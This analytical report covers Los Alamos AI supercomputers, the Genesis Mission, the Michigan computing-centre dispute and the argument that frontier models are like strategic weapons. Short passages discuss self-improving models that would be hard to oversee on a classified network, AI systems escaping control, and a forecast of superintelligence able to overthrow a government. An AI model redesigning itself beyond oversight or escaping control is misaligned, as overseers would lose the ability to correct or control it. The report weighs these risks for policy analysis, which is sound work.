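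Mission will run only on the classified network and replace an older machine called Crossroads. NNSA wants to use it to assess and modernise weapons without nuclear tests. HPE, which is building both Mission and Vision, promises that Mission will have four times the performance of Crossroads. Vision will restore much of what researchers lost when Venado moved to the classified network. Los Alamos also plans a third machine, Veritas, which NVIDIA announced alongside the other two, and a computing centre with the University of Michigan.

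Vision's schedule appears to have slipped. In August 2025 the laboratory planned to install its next AI machine for basic science in 2026. That October it expected Vision to be running in 2027, the Los Alamos Daily Post reported. By July 2026, NNSA (2026) expected full deployment of Mission and Vision "in 2027 and 2028", with only a first server due that summer, for testing. Mission's date is still 2027, so Vision has probably moved to 2028. Supercomputers at Los Alamos last three to five years, so a one-year delay is long by comparison.

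### What the gap in scale allows

Jason Pruet says a typical university has 50 to 100 GPUs. Venado has 2,560, about 26 to 51 times as many, so a professor who gets time on it can attempt work that would be hopeless on a university's own GPUs.

The gap between Venado and the largest private machines is much bigger. Colossus 2, one of the largest AI data centres, has roughly a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of computing equipment. The Top500 list of supercomputers records about 1.7 megawatts for Venado and 30 for El Capitan. A one-gigawatt site therefore has the power of nearly 600 Venados, or about 33 El Capitans. The gap in computing capacity is even larger for Venado, because its chips are older and do less with each watt.

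Mission and Vision, part of a $370 million Energy Department investment (HPE, 2025), won't close the gap. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. At that price, $370 million buys about seven megawatts, or four Venados by power. The laboratory might get somewhat more because it already has a building, but not a hundred times more. By comparison, *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports a contract under which a single supplier will provide OpenAI with 457 megawatts.

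Megawatts don't show directly what a machine can train. A rough formula does:

*t* = *C* / (*n* × *r* × *u*)

Here *t* is the training time in seconds, *C* is the number of arithmetic operations the training takes, *n* is the number of GPUs, *r* is the peak speed of each GPU and *u* is the fraction of that peak the developer achieves. Each of Venado's GPUs can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers often use for training. If *u* is 40%, which is a good rate, the whole machine does about 10¹⁸ operations a second.

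Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, has estimated *C* at about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. With nothing else running, Venado would take about eight months to train GPT-4 and 16 years to train Grok 4. Los Alamos therefore could not train a current model on Venado, and could barely train one as large as the best of 2023, even if it were willing to stop all other work on the machine and nothing went wrong.

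The laboratory has enough computing power to train an existing model further. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (each of the numbers in the weights) for each token of new text. If a model has 100 billion parameters and the laboratory has 100 billion tokens of its own material, which is more than ten times the length of the English Wikipedia, the total is 6 × 10²² operations. Venado could do that in about 17 hours. Real projects take longer because researchers have to prepare the data and repeat runs. The laboratory would also need clean records and permission to alter the model.

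Agents could quickly overload a machine that has ample capacity for chat. A person asks a chatbot a few questions an hour, but an agent may call the model thousands of times for one task, and the laboratories want many agents working at once.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The mission, led by Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. It plans to link the 17 national laboratories' supercomputers, data and experimental equipment into one platform, so that an AI system can propose an experiment, have it run and learn from the result. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) lists national security as one of the mission's three areas,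 along with energy and basic science. The security work includes using AI to help keep nuclear weapons safe and reliable and to develop defence materials faster.

The sums reported for Genesis cover different things. Vox described a $320 million initiative at the launch. In March 2026 the department invited applications for $293 million in research funding, according to Nuclear News' *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications* (2026). *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reported that by July the figure for the whole mission was $5 billion, with several federal agencies contributing. These sums should not be added together, and the $5 billion may not all be new money. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis.

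The research money is spread widely. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) listed 278 awards in July. Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The largest was $60 million over three years to make nuclear power stations quicker to build and cheaper to run. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) added 12 large awards in October, worth $159 million in total or about $13 million each, and counted 297 projects for the first year. These sums are useful to a research team, but none would pay for training a frontier model. The teams get access to models from industry partners instead.

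Los Alamos leads seven of the July projects and takes part in 19 others, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission funding awarded to seven Los Alamos projects* (2026). One would automate the testing that new nuclear fuel must pass. In another, researchers will train models to turn a scientific problem into working code, with rewards based on measurements. A third uses agents to design systems through a process like evolution. The rest cover fusion materials, underground fractures, oil and gas or other subsurface energy, and forecasting water supplies from ocean and ice conditions.

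Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others* describes the six projects the lab leads. Agent Bayes is probably the closest to the concerns of a weapons laboratory. It would help scientists choose experiments and compare theories by how well each explains the evidence, and engineers who can't test a warhead face much the same problem. The other five projects deal with fusion materials, mineral prospecting, fluid flow, clouds and geothermal energy.

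None of the 13 is openly a weapons project, partly because these are public awards for mostly unclassified science and the weapons side of Genesis is developing separately. Gil announced in July that the mission's list of national challenges would grow to 33. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* reports that several of the new or revised challenges concern national security, and that about half of those deal with detecting nuclear threats, deterrence and non-proliferation. ExchangeMonitor's *Gil* (2026) reports that the NNSA will use the shared AI infrastructure for its own research challenges.

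The NNSA had begun looking for suppliers a week after the launch. It asked AI developers, cloud companies, universities and think tanks how they could help it build and run AI on classified systems, prepare data for training, improve models, and organise partnerships (NNSA, 2025). Replies were due by 23 January 2026. One stated purpose was "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines", which is much blunter than anything in the Los Alamos project list.

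The NNSA also said it wanted "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering" without explaining the phrase. It may only mean models that researchers retrain on the results of their own simulations. That would be useful and fairly ordinary, but a system that redesigned itself on a classified network would be very hard to oversee. A request for information doesn't commit the government to buying anything, so the wording shows only what the agency hoped for at the end of 2025.

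Gil said the department was already deploying AI agents across its laboratories and working towards a broader network (Dille, *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*, 3 December 2026). Earl Lawrence at Los Alamos told Vox he was excited about getting AI out of the "computational world" and working with experimental facilities. An agent that operates laboratory equipment can ruin a sample or damage the equipment when it goes wrong, whereas one that can only run simulations wastes computer time, so each new connection needs its own limits.

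### The computing roadmap

Genesis connects machines that mostly do open science. For secret work, NSPM-11 gave the president's science adviser and budget director until 3 September 2026 to write a separate roadmap for giving every national security agency adequate access to advanced computing. The White House wanted the roadmap to include an AI test range and new high-security AI computing centres built for systems "operating at scale".

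The memorandum doesn't define a test range, but by analogy with a missile range, it would presumably be a place where agencies could try models on realistic secret tasks, and attack the models, without endangering a working network. Venado can't easily serve as a test range while doing its existing work, because a test that crashed the machine would interrupt three laboratories.

Three months after the deadline, there is no confirmed public version of the roadmap. Officials may still have met the deadline, since the memorandum didn't require them to publish the roadmap and parts of it would almost certainly be secret. Funding is a better indicator of progress. Both the computing centres and the test range are "subject to the availability of appropriations", so neither can go far until Congress pays for it, and spending on that scale is difficult to hide completely.

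### Build or buy

The plainest argument against the government training its own frontier model is cost, but that argument only shows that a laboratory can't afford it. At Huang's price, a one-gigawatt data centre would take eight to ten years of the roughly $6 billion a year that goes to Los Alamos's weapons programmes. The United States spends close to a trillion dollars a year on defence and could find $55 billion if it thought the model essential.

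Other objections are harder to resolve with more funding. The people who know how to train frontier models mostly work for a few companies, which pay far more than the government. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that "for the very first time", on a very large scale, the laboratory was not in a leadership role. A company can also spread the cost of a model over millions of customers and start on the next one immediately. A government model would serve far fewer people, and officials would have to ask Congress for more money every year or two to keep up.

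Venado already runs a company's model in secret, so secrecy alone does not require a public model, though people who want one often cite it as a reason. A laboratory could also run an open-weight model in secret without a company's agreement, but that model would usually be weaker.

Provenance is a better reason for a government to train its own model. Weapons engineers expect to know where every part of a warhead came from. If they buy finished weights, they can test how the model behaves, but they can't check what text it was trained on or whether somebody tampered with the training. A government that trained its own model could check both. It still couldn't guarantee good behaviour. AI companies know exactly what they trained their models on, and are still regularly surprised by how they behave. The gain is probably too small to justify a model that would be worse at almost everything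 else.

The Manhattan Project, which people tend to cite in favour of the government building its own models, combined government ownership with private contracting. DuPont, a chemical company, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, but the government owned the plant and the plutonium. At Los Alamos today, the government owns the computer and has a copy of a model that very likely still belongs to OpenAI.

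Buying is therefore the realistic way for the laboratories to get general-purpose models. Pruet conceded this, and NSPM-11 is based on the same assumption. The laboratories still have good reason to build smaller specialist models from their own data, partly because that work would keep enough skilled staff to judge what the companies sell them. For the large models, they should bargain hardest over the terms that neither side has made public at Los Alamos: the right to keep the weights, to train them further, and to receive a replacement before the old model falls too far behind.

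## University partnerships and the Michigan computing centre dispute

Los Alamos also needs things it can't get from OpenAI or Nvidia, such as young scientists and a place to put its next computers. *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* (Rohde, 2026), a policy brief by a University of Michigan historian, reports that the lab's New Mexico site is running short of space and water for them. A university can offer land, a power connection, a municipal water supply and the ability to borrow. In return it gets computing time, research contracts and the prestige of having a very large computer.

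The University of Michigan and Los Alamos already worked closely together. The university's *Advancing Discovery for the Public Good* reports nearly 2,000 joint papers since 1973. Since 2018 the laboratory has hosted more than 120 of the university's students and hired 32 of its graduates as postdoctoral researchers. In May 2024 the two institutions began a five-year, $15 million research contract to develop AI and modelling techniques, led by Karthik Duraisamy, a professor of aerospace engineering. Part of the work is on turbulent plasma, which is relevant to fusion power and the origin of stars but also, Rohde points out, to modelling nuclear weapons.

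In December 2024 they announced a computing centre that would cost $1.25 billion, more than 80 times the value of that contract.

### The building and the site

The University of Michigan's FAQ describes a federal facility of 240,000 square feet, which would do some classified work, and an academic one of about 50,000 square feet for research that anyone can read. Rohde puts the split at 85% for Los Alamos and 15% for the university. *University of Michigan regents override community opposition* (2026), an article from the World Socialist Web Site, which opposes the project, reports that the electricity would be split roughly 90% to 10%. The university would still get about 5 of the 50 megawatts planned for the opening, which is more than nearly all universities have and about three times what Venado uses.

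The site is in Ypsilanti Township, a few miles from the main campus in Ann Arbor. The university's governing board, the regents, approved buying 20 acres on Textile Road in October 2024, two months before the announcement, and another 124 acres in June 2025. The township's leaders preferred a site at Willow Run, a former bomber factory. The university studied that site for months but concluded building there could spread old contamination. It chose Textile Road in August 2026.

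On 19 November 2026 the regents voted 7–1 to approve $785 million in construction costs (Giella, 2026, *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"*). The first phase will cost $450 million, according to *Critics Call Michigan Data Center a “Trojan Horse” for Nuclear Research* (Harb, 2026). Environmental studies should continue until March 2027, and construction should start late that year, although in February 2025 the university expected to start building in 2026. Its FAQ still lists 2030 as the start of operations, but Giella reports that the centre will open in 2031.

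### Who pays

According to the FAQ, the $1.25 billion would consist of $300 million from Los Alamos, $220 million of the university's own money, $630 million in financing arranged by the university, and $100 million from the state of Michigan.

The $300 million figure is in doubt. The university's president, Domenico Grasso, told Congresswoman Debbie Dingell in October 2026 that the laboratory "has made no commitment of funds". A Los Alamos spokesperson then told Giella that any funding would need a separate agreement, and that the classified centre was not in the NNSA's budget plans for future years. Steven Ceccio, who leads the project for the university, said that Los Alamos would invest no capital at the start but would help cover the cost. The $300 million may be what the university hopes to collect from its tenant over time, which would be a normal way to pay for a building, but no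 lease has been signed yet.

If the university borrows $630 million at 4.5% over 30 years, it will owe about $39 million a year whether or not Los Alamos moves in. If it also has to borrow the missing $300 million, the annual payment rises to about $57 million, or 8% of the $699 million of its own money it spent on research in fiscal 2025. The university could afford that, but it would have noticeably less money for other research.

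Rohde writes that the university's support for Los Alamos "will dwarf its investment in all other research". That claim compares a one-time expense of $850 million, mostly borrowed, with a single year of research spending. A stronger objection is that the university would carry most of the risk for a building mostly used by someone else.

If the NNSA's AI budget pays for machines in Michigan, Section 3117 would prevent Los Alamos from using them mainly for cancer or climate research, even if both partners wanted to.

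### Power and water

The University of Michigan expects the centre to use about 50 megawatts when it opens and up to 100 after several years. The university will pay for a dedicated substation, which it says will protect residents' supply and bills. Backup generators would cover only 10% of the load and burn treated vegetable oil. According to the FAQ, the centre will use less than a tenth as much energy as commercial data centres. That is true of the gigawatt sites that AI companies are building, but not of commercial data centres in general. The university also has solar contracts to match the centre's "academic energy needs", a phrase that leaves out Los Alamos, the main user.

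The FAQ gives no figure for water use. It rules out drawing water from the Huron River, which borders the site, or from local groundwater. The local utility would supply water from the Detroit River, and the university is studying whether it could use reclaimed wastewater for cooling.

Giella reports a university estimate of up to 650,000 gallons (about 2.5 million litres) of water a day at full size. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so evaporating that amount each day could remove an average of 68 megawatts, around two-thirds of the centre's full load. The estimate therefore seems to be for a building cooled mainly by evaporation. In July the university and Los Alamos wrote that they had originally planned evaporative cooling but were now exploring a closed loop, which reuses its water and would "drastically reduce or eliminate" the daily demand. But closed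 systems usually need more electricity. Until the university chooses a cooling system, neither supporters nor critics can know how much water the centre will use.

### From AI research to nuclear stewardship

The University of Michigan's first announcement, *U-M, Los Alamos National Laboratory to jointly develop Michigan-based AI research center*, emphasised discovery, jobs and the state's place in the "growing AI ecosystem". Two months later, its *U Michigan announces most advanced AI research complex* (2025) described Los Alamos's half of the work as "critical national security AI challenges", which a reader could easily have taken to mean defending power grids against hackers.

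At an open house in January 2026, the student newspaper, the Michigan Daily, asked Patrick Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos, whether the laboratory would use its part of the centre for nuclear weapons research. Fitch replied, "The short answer is yes." One of two planned computers would handle secret weapons data. Fitch also said that weapons research, including work on plutonium pits, would be a big part of the centre's mission, according to Exchange Monitor's *Proposed UMich data center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research* (2026).

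By July the wording was more careful. In a letter to Dingell co-signed by the Los Alamos director, Thom Mason, Grasso (2026) wrote that research at the centre "could also address" the laboratory's core mission of providing nuclear deterrence options, but added that it would be reasonable to assume that any computing funded by the laboratory's budgets contributes to nuclear security. The later FAQ drops the "could" and lists "nuclear stewardship" of the existing stockpile, which is narrower than deterrence options because those might include new warheads.

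The centre's name also changed, from an AI research centre to a "research computing center". This may be because AI data centres had become unpopular in Michigan, or because much weapons work is conventional simulation.

The university's FAQ is least convincing on security. In it, the university assures residents that facilities handling "sensitive information" belong at specialised federal sites and not in university settings. Further down the same page, it lists classified research among the purposes of the federal facility. These statements conflict unless the federal facility doesn't count as a university setting, in which case the assurance is of no use to the people living near it.

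### Rohde's brief and the Willow Run Laboratories

Rohde published the brief on 28 August 2026, about two weeks after the university chose the site. Its main arguments are that secrecy conflicts with a university's purpose, that weapons money changes what researchers choose to study, and that the university has already tried something similar and given it up.

The earlier attempt was the Willow Run Laboratories. In 1946 the federal government sold the university the bomber factory's site for $1, on the understanding that it would do military research there. The staff worked mostly on classified contracts, including missile defence and surveillance, and could not join the faculty. In the 1950s a committee of the university's own scientists and engineers could not "agree on any basic justification" for the arrangement, but recommended keeping it because it was so lucrative. Project Michigan,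 a programme on battlefield surveillance, had brought in $28 million by 1963.

The university set aside $250,000 of Project Michigan's money for faculty grants to build closer ties between the laboratories and the campus. Psychologists presented their research on stress and group decisions as a contribution to surveillance, and philosophers did the same with theories of logic. Defence officials called this "painting projects blue". The professors did it voluntarily to get military grants.

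During the Vietnam War, Willow Run's researchers developed sensors for detecting guerrillas, and some travelled to Vietnam and Thailand to help the armed forces use such technology. In 1968 the faculty senate and the regents barred research whose specific purpose was to kill or incapacitate people, and restricted contracts that let sponsors control publication. The regents cut the university's ties to the laboratories in 1972.

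Rohde's case on secrecy is strong. Officials have admitted that the university will probably not know what Los Alamos is doing in its part of the new centre. At Willow Run, a committee of university officials with security clearances could at least review the contracts. Secrecy also limited Willow Run's civilian benefits. Its sensors could have detected crop disease and oil spills, but military sponsors stopped the staff from sharing them with the university's environmental scientists.

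The evidence on redirected research is more mixed. Rohde notes that by 1949 the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied 96% of federal money for the physical sciences on campuses, and that by the mid-1960s three-quarters of new physics PhDs were in nuclear or solid-state physics. But solid-state physics also produced the transistor, and the electronics industry wanted those graduates as much as the armed forces did. Michigan today is also far less dependent on one sponsor. The University of Michigan puts its Los Alamos contracts at $40 million in total. Even if it spent all of that in one year, it would be under 2% of its research spending from all sources, which was $2.16 billion in fiscal 2025. Los Alamos will have much more influence on research in computational science, where it would be next door with the biggest computer, and where cuts at the civilian science agencies have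 left researchers with fewer alternatives.

Jason Pruet cited the same post-war decades as a model for AI, because the government paid for machines that universities couldn't afford, while Rohde treats them as a warning. The Michigan plan doesn't quite fit Pruet's model, since a university and a state would raise most of the money for a building that mainly serves the government.

### The case for the centre

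The best argument for the centre is that stockpile stewardship depends on simulation, and the computers must be housed somewhere. People who don't want nuclear testing to resume have a reason to want stewardship done well, even if they dislike the weapons. This is a serious answer to anyone who thinks the work itself is shameful, but it doesn't show that a university should own the building.

Grasso and Mason also rightly deny that there will be plutonium or manufacturing on the site, and the FAQ rules out real-time support for military operations. The letter traces the phrase "Tier 1 High Value Target Risk" to a township resolution and letters from the township's attorney, and says no state or federal agency has classified the centre that way. It also calls computer modelling "fundamentally different" from making weapons. The two do differ, but every warhead certification now relies on modelling.

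The university also argues that its researchers need more computing. It cites an AI tool that examines brain tissue during surgery and has cut the share of patients left with residual tumour from one in four to one in 25. But the researchers achieved this wonderful result without the new centre. It also isn't clear that the university needs Los Alamos in order to expand. The academic part has about 17% of the floor space, and 17% of $1.25 billion is roughly $215 million, close to what the university plans to contribute directly. This estimate is rough, because a small centre would cost more per square foot and wouldn't have the laboratory's specialists. Still, the university should explain why it can't spend $220 million on its own computing centre.

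Rohde's alternative is the Michigan Memorial-Phoenix Project, which the university launched in 1948 to study peaceful uses of the atom. By 1955 it had raised $7.4 million, worth about $92.5 million today, mostly from private gifts. It supported work on the bubble chamber, a Nobel Prize-winning instrument for tracking particles. Private donors would be unlikely to pay for a centre the size of the Los Alamos one, but they might well help fund an academic centre.

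The centre should also create about 300 construction jobs, more than 200 research posts and 30 to 50 technical jobs. The university says that 80% of the main plot will stay green, and that the township had already approved a large Amazon distribution centre there, which would have brought more traffic.

### The township's objections

Many residents' first complaint is that nobody consulted them. The university held its first open house in September 2025, on its own campus, and didn't hold one in the township until January 2026, 15 months after the regents approved the first land purchase. As a state university, it is exempt from local zoning and pays no property tax, so the township can't refuse permission and won't collect much if the project goes ahead. The university has promised the greater Ypsilanti area $5 million over five years, which is 0.4% of the project's cost. Local officials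 rejected the idea of a deal, as the title of Allnutt (2026), *‘We don't want your community benefits’*, shows.

Paul Brown, the only regent to vote no, said that forcing the project on the township "looks like environmental racism". Jimmie Wilson, who represents Ypsilanti in the state legislature, called the university's conduct a betrayal of public trust. In June, House Democrats introduced a bill to end the university's power to buy land without local consent. After the university chose the site, Dingell (2026) told it that it could not keep disregarding the community's concerns simply because it disagreed with them. The United Tribes of Michigan asked for consultation because the area contains burial sites. The university replied that a preliminary search had found no sign of artefacts on the plot. Other objections concern noise, generator fumes and the river.

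Some opponents care more about nuclear weapons. Epperson (2026) interviewed nonproliferation experts about this concern in *U-M’s proposed computing center draws concerns over role in nuclear weapons modernization*. A quieter building with a closed cooling loop might satisfy a resident of Textile Road, but not someone who objects to new warheads.

The township plans to sue, according to *U-M Regents approve 'research computing center' in Ypsilanti Township* (Samilton, 2026). It could also try to block the centre by limiting its access to water. *Ypsilanti utility board halts University of Michigan nuclear weapons data center* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026) reports that the local utility's board voted unanimously in April 2026 for a resolution proposing a 12-month halt to water and sewer connections for new data centres. A halt that began then would expire before construction starts, so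 the utility would have to extend it to block the centre. If the university chooses closed-loop cooling, it will also need much less water from the utility.

### Is Michigan typical?

Universities have helped run weapons laboratories since the 1940s, but usually on government property and with government money. The University of California managed Los Alamos alone for more than 60 years from 1943, and now helps manage it as a member of Triad, alongside Texas A&M and the research organisation Battelle. The government owns the site, covers the costs and pays the contractor a fee. University of California officials share responsibility for how the laboratory operates, and some have the clearances to see its classified work.

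Michigan would have almost the reverse arrangement. It would own the building and owe the debt, but have no part in managing the secret work. This would partly protect the university from blame for the research, but leave it very little say over what is done there. Rules like those of 1968 might not give it more say, because they governed research contracts, and Michigan, as landlord, would not be contracting for its tenant's research.

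Rohde writes that universities withdrew from such relationships more than 50 years ago. MIT, Stanford, Columbia and others did give up defence laboratories in that period, but Johns Hopkins still runs its Applied Physics Laboratory, and MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which does a great deal of classified work. It is fairly normal for an American research university to work with weapons scientists, but unusual for one to borrow hundreds of millions of dollars to house them.

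### What a university could require

Rohde wants the university to disclose what research and teaching will happen at the centre, and how much of it will be classified. Los Alamos could answer much of this without revealing secrets. It could publish each year's split of computer time between weapons, other security work and open science. The university could publish the lease.

The university could also ask for a fixed number of hours on any unclassified machine that Los Alamos installs. The university couldn't share the classified machine, because only people with a clearance could log in. Los Alamos moved Venado onto the classified network, so the contract would need to stop it from doing the same with an unclassified machine in Michigan without the university's consent.

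A small committee of cleared faculty members could check that the secret part of the work stays within agreed limits. They couldn't tell their colleagues what they had seen, but they could report publicly whether Los Alamos had kept to the agreement. Willow Run had cleared reviewers and still ended badly, so this would work only if the committee could suspend the lease.

Rohde's most demanding proposal is a binding deliberation involving faculty, students, staff and residents. It matters that the deliberation be binding, because in 1990 the University of California's regents renewed the contracts to run Los Alamos and Livermore even though most faculty members who voted in a poll wanted to end them. Michigan's regents have already voted for the centre, so they would have to agree to be overruled, which seems unlikely. Disclosure and reserved hours are more realistic, and are best negotiated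 before the university sells the bonds, because Los Alamos will have more bargaining power once the university has an expensive building and only one likely tenant.

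## The case that frontier models are comparable to strategic weapons

Mike Lang at Los Alamos thinks it is a mistake to call AI a weapon, and Jason Pruet suggested only that it might give some nations a decisive advantage. Writers outside the laboratories have based whole strategies on that possibility. They are mostly writing about models that don't exist yet, but they think such models could arrive within a few years and that governments should prepare now.

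*Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, made the case at the greatest length. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on how to control very capable models. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any job a person can do remotely, by about 2027, and vastly superhuman systems about a year later. He thought these systems would give whichever country had them a decisive military advantage. He complained that the leading laboratories treated security as an afterthought and were practically handing their secrets to China, and he wanted the US government to take charge of AGI development.

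That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The top one, MeriTalk reported, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which the commission defined as systems that match or beat people across all cognitive domains. Commissioner Jacob Helberg argued that countries first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. The commission offered little evidence that China had a comparable programme.

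In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They agreed that superintelligence could upset the balance of power, but they thought China would notice and sabotage an American crash programme, so they wanted the great powers to hold each other back. People who consider frontier models comparable to strategic weapons can therefore still disagree about whether to race to build them.

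### The argument in four steps

The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Models can do work that now depends on scarce experts, and anyone who has the weights can run as many copies as their computers allow.
2. AI research is itself expert work, so better models speed up the development of still better ones, and a small lead grows into a large one.
3. A country with a large enough lead can develop weapons and defences that its rivals can't answer, perhaps including a way around nuclear deterrence.
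4. Rivals that see this coming will race to catch up, steal the model or sabotage the project.

If all of this is true, a model could matter to a state's survival as much as its missiles do.

The claim about expert labour is the easiest to accept. Jim Mitre of RAND asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). The United States employs somewhat under two million software developers, so its top 1% is fewer than 20,000 people. No country could hire or train a million such programmers, but a model could do their work if it were good enough at programming and cheap enough to run.

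### Does AI speed up AI research?

The case depends mostly on the claim that a lead will grow. The leading countries are now only months apart. How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast the technology is advancing, even if it seems too small to go to war over.

Suppose a country's AI becomes *g* times as effective each year, its lead is *L* years, and automated research multiplies its pace by *s*. By the time its rival has reached the point where the leader started, the leader is ahead by a factor of

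*g*^(*s* × *L*)

If *g* is 3 and the lead is six months, then at the ordinary pace of research (*s* = 1) the leader's AI is about 1.7 times as effective as the follower's. If research goes ten times as fast, it is about 240 times as effective with the same lead. So Hendrycks and colleagues can accept that China is close behind today and still worry that faster research would widen the gap in effectiveness.

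A speed-up that large would probably have to feed on itself. Imagine a company with a fixed number of chips whose models do all of its research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many researchers. However, good ideas also get harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total amount of research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

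2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each takes about 71% as long, and progress accelerates until it runs into some other limit. If *r* is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last and the acceleration fizzles out. Researchers call the runaway case a software-only singularity. Whether it happens depends on whether *r* stays above 1, and nobody has measured *r* well for research that machines do on their own.

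Companies can measure how much of the work agents already do. In *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 18 November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35% over the same period, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

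Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but only 25% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

These percentages don't translate directly into speed. Even if agents instantly did 46% of all research work, and not just 46% of what people chose to give them, people would still have to do the other 54%, so research would go about 1.9 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). For a tenfold speed-up, agents would have to do 90% of the work, including deciding what is worth trying. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. They said that people had come up with the ideas the company sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had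 "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. If that is right, agents are starting to take over the most important part of the work that people still do.

The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next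 year.

With a speed-up of 1.9, the six-month lead in the example would make the leader's AI about 2.8 times as effective as its rival's, rather than 1.7 times. That is a useful advantage, but far less than 240 times. The 2.8 figure is probably too high, since the rival has agents too.

The acceleration may not extend far beyond software. Epoch AI found it on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by trial and error. Much AI research can be checked this way, but submarine design cannot. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure as they grow, so outsiders may also find it harder to follow further progress.

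Experts still disagree about how quickly AI will advance, though less than one might expect. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put the chance of a software-only singularity over the next three years at 10–20% and gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of the singularity above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, said in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

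Even Erdil, the sceptic here, gives an uncomfortably high estimate. A defence ministry told of a 10% chance that a rival would neutralise its missiles within three years would certainly plan for it. But planning for a possibility is different from treating it as a fact, and the companies have so far measured roughly a doubling of pace.

### From a lead to a decisive advantage

In this debate, a decisive advantage is a lead so great that even a nuclear-armed rival could not seriously resist. Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. *AGI as National Security*, a set of notes on his essay, summarizes his argument that a technological lead of 20 to 30 years produced total dominance over an army of similar size, and that superintelligence could compress a century of progress into a few years.

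The war shows what better technology can do, but also how long it takes to reach the battlefield. The Pentagon began work on stealth aircraft in the 1970s, and then had to build them, train crews and work out how to use them. AI might greatly shorten the design stage. It would do less to speed up shipbuilding, testing and training, at least until it could run factories as well as it writes software.

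A nuclear deterrent is harder to defeat than an army. Suppose a country keeps ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the ten attempts are independent, the chance of sinking all of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That leaves a 40% risk that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. The attacker's odds improve if one discovery, such as a new kind of sensor, exposes every submarine at once, which is the sort of breakthrough Aschenbrenner has in mind. But the attacker would have to trust the sensor completely before using it, and could hardly rehearse the attack.

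Mitre's testimony is useful because it doesn't assume that advantage must come from one great invention. He and his RAND colleague Joel Predd list five problems that AGI might create:

- "wonder weapons" that give one side a sudden, decisive edge
- broader shifts in national power, as some countries use AI to become richer and better organised
- non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction
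- AI systems that act on their own and escape control
- instability, as states react to what they fear a rival is about to do

Only wonder weapons closely fit the decisive-advantage argument. A broad shift in power could be just as important, but it would take years and would benefit the country that used AI best, which might not be the one that built it first. Help for non-experts gives no state an advantage. Instability doesn't require anyone to succeed, because a government that believes its rival is close to superintelligence could start a war whether or not it is right.

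Governments so far haven't acted as if they believed frontier models are comparable to strategic weapons. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. He expected governments to tighten control of AI as its military importance became clear, but Washington has loosened export controls and encouraged commercial deals. Officials may not accept the argument, or they may accept it but find the money hard to turn down.

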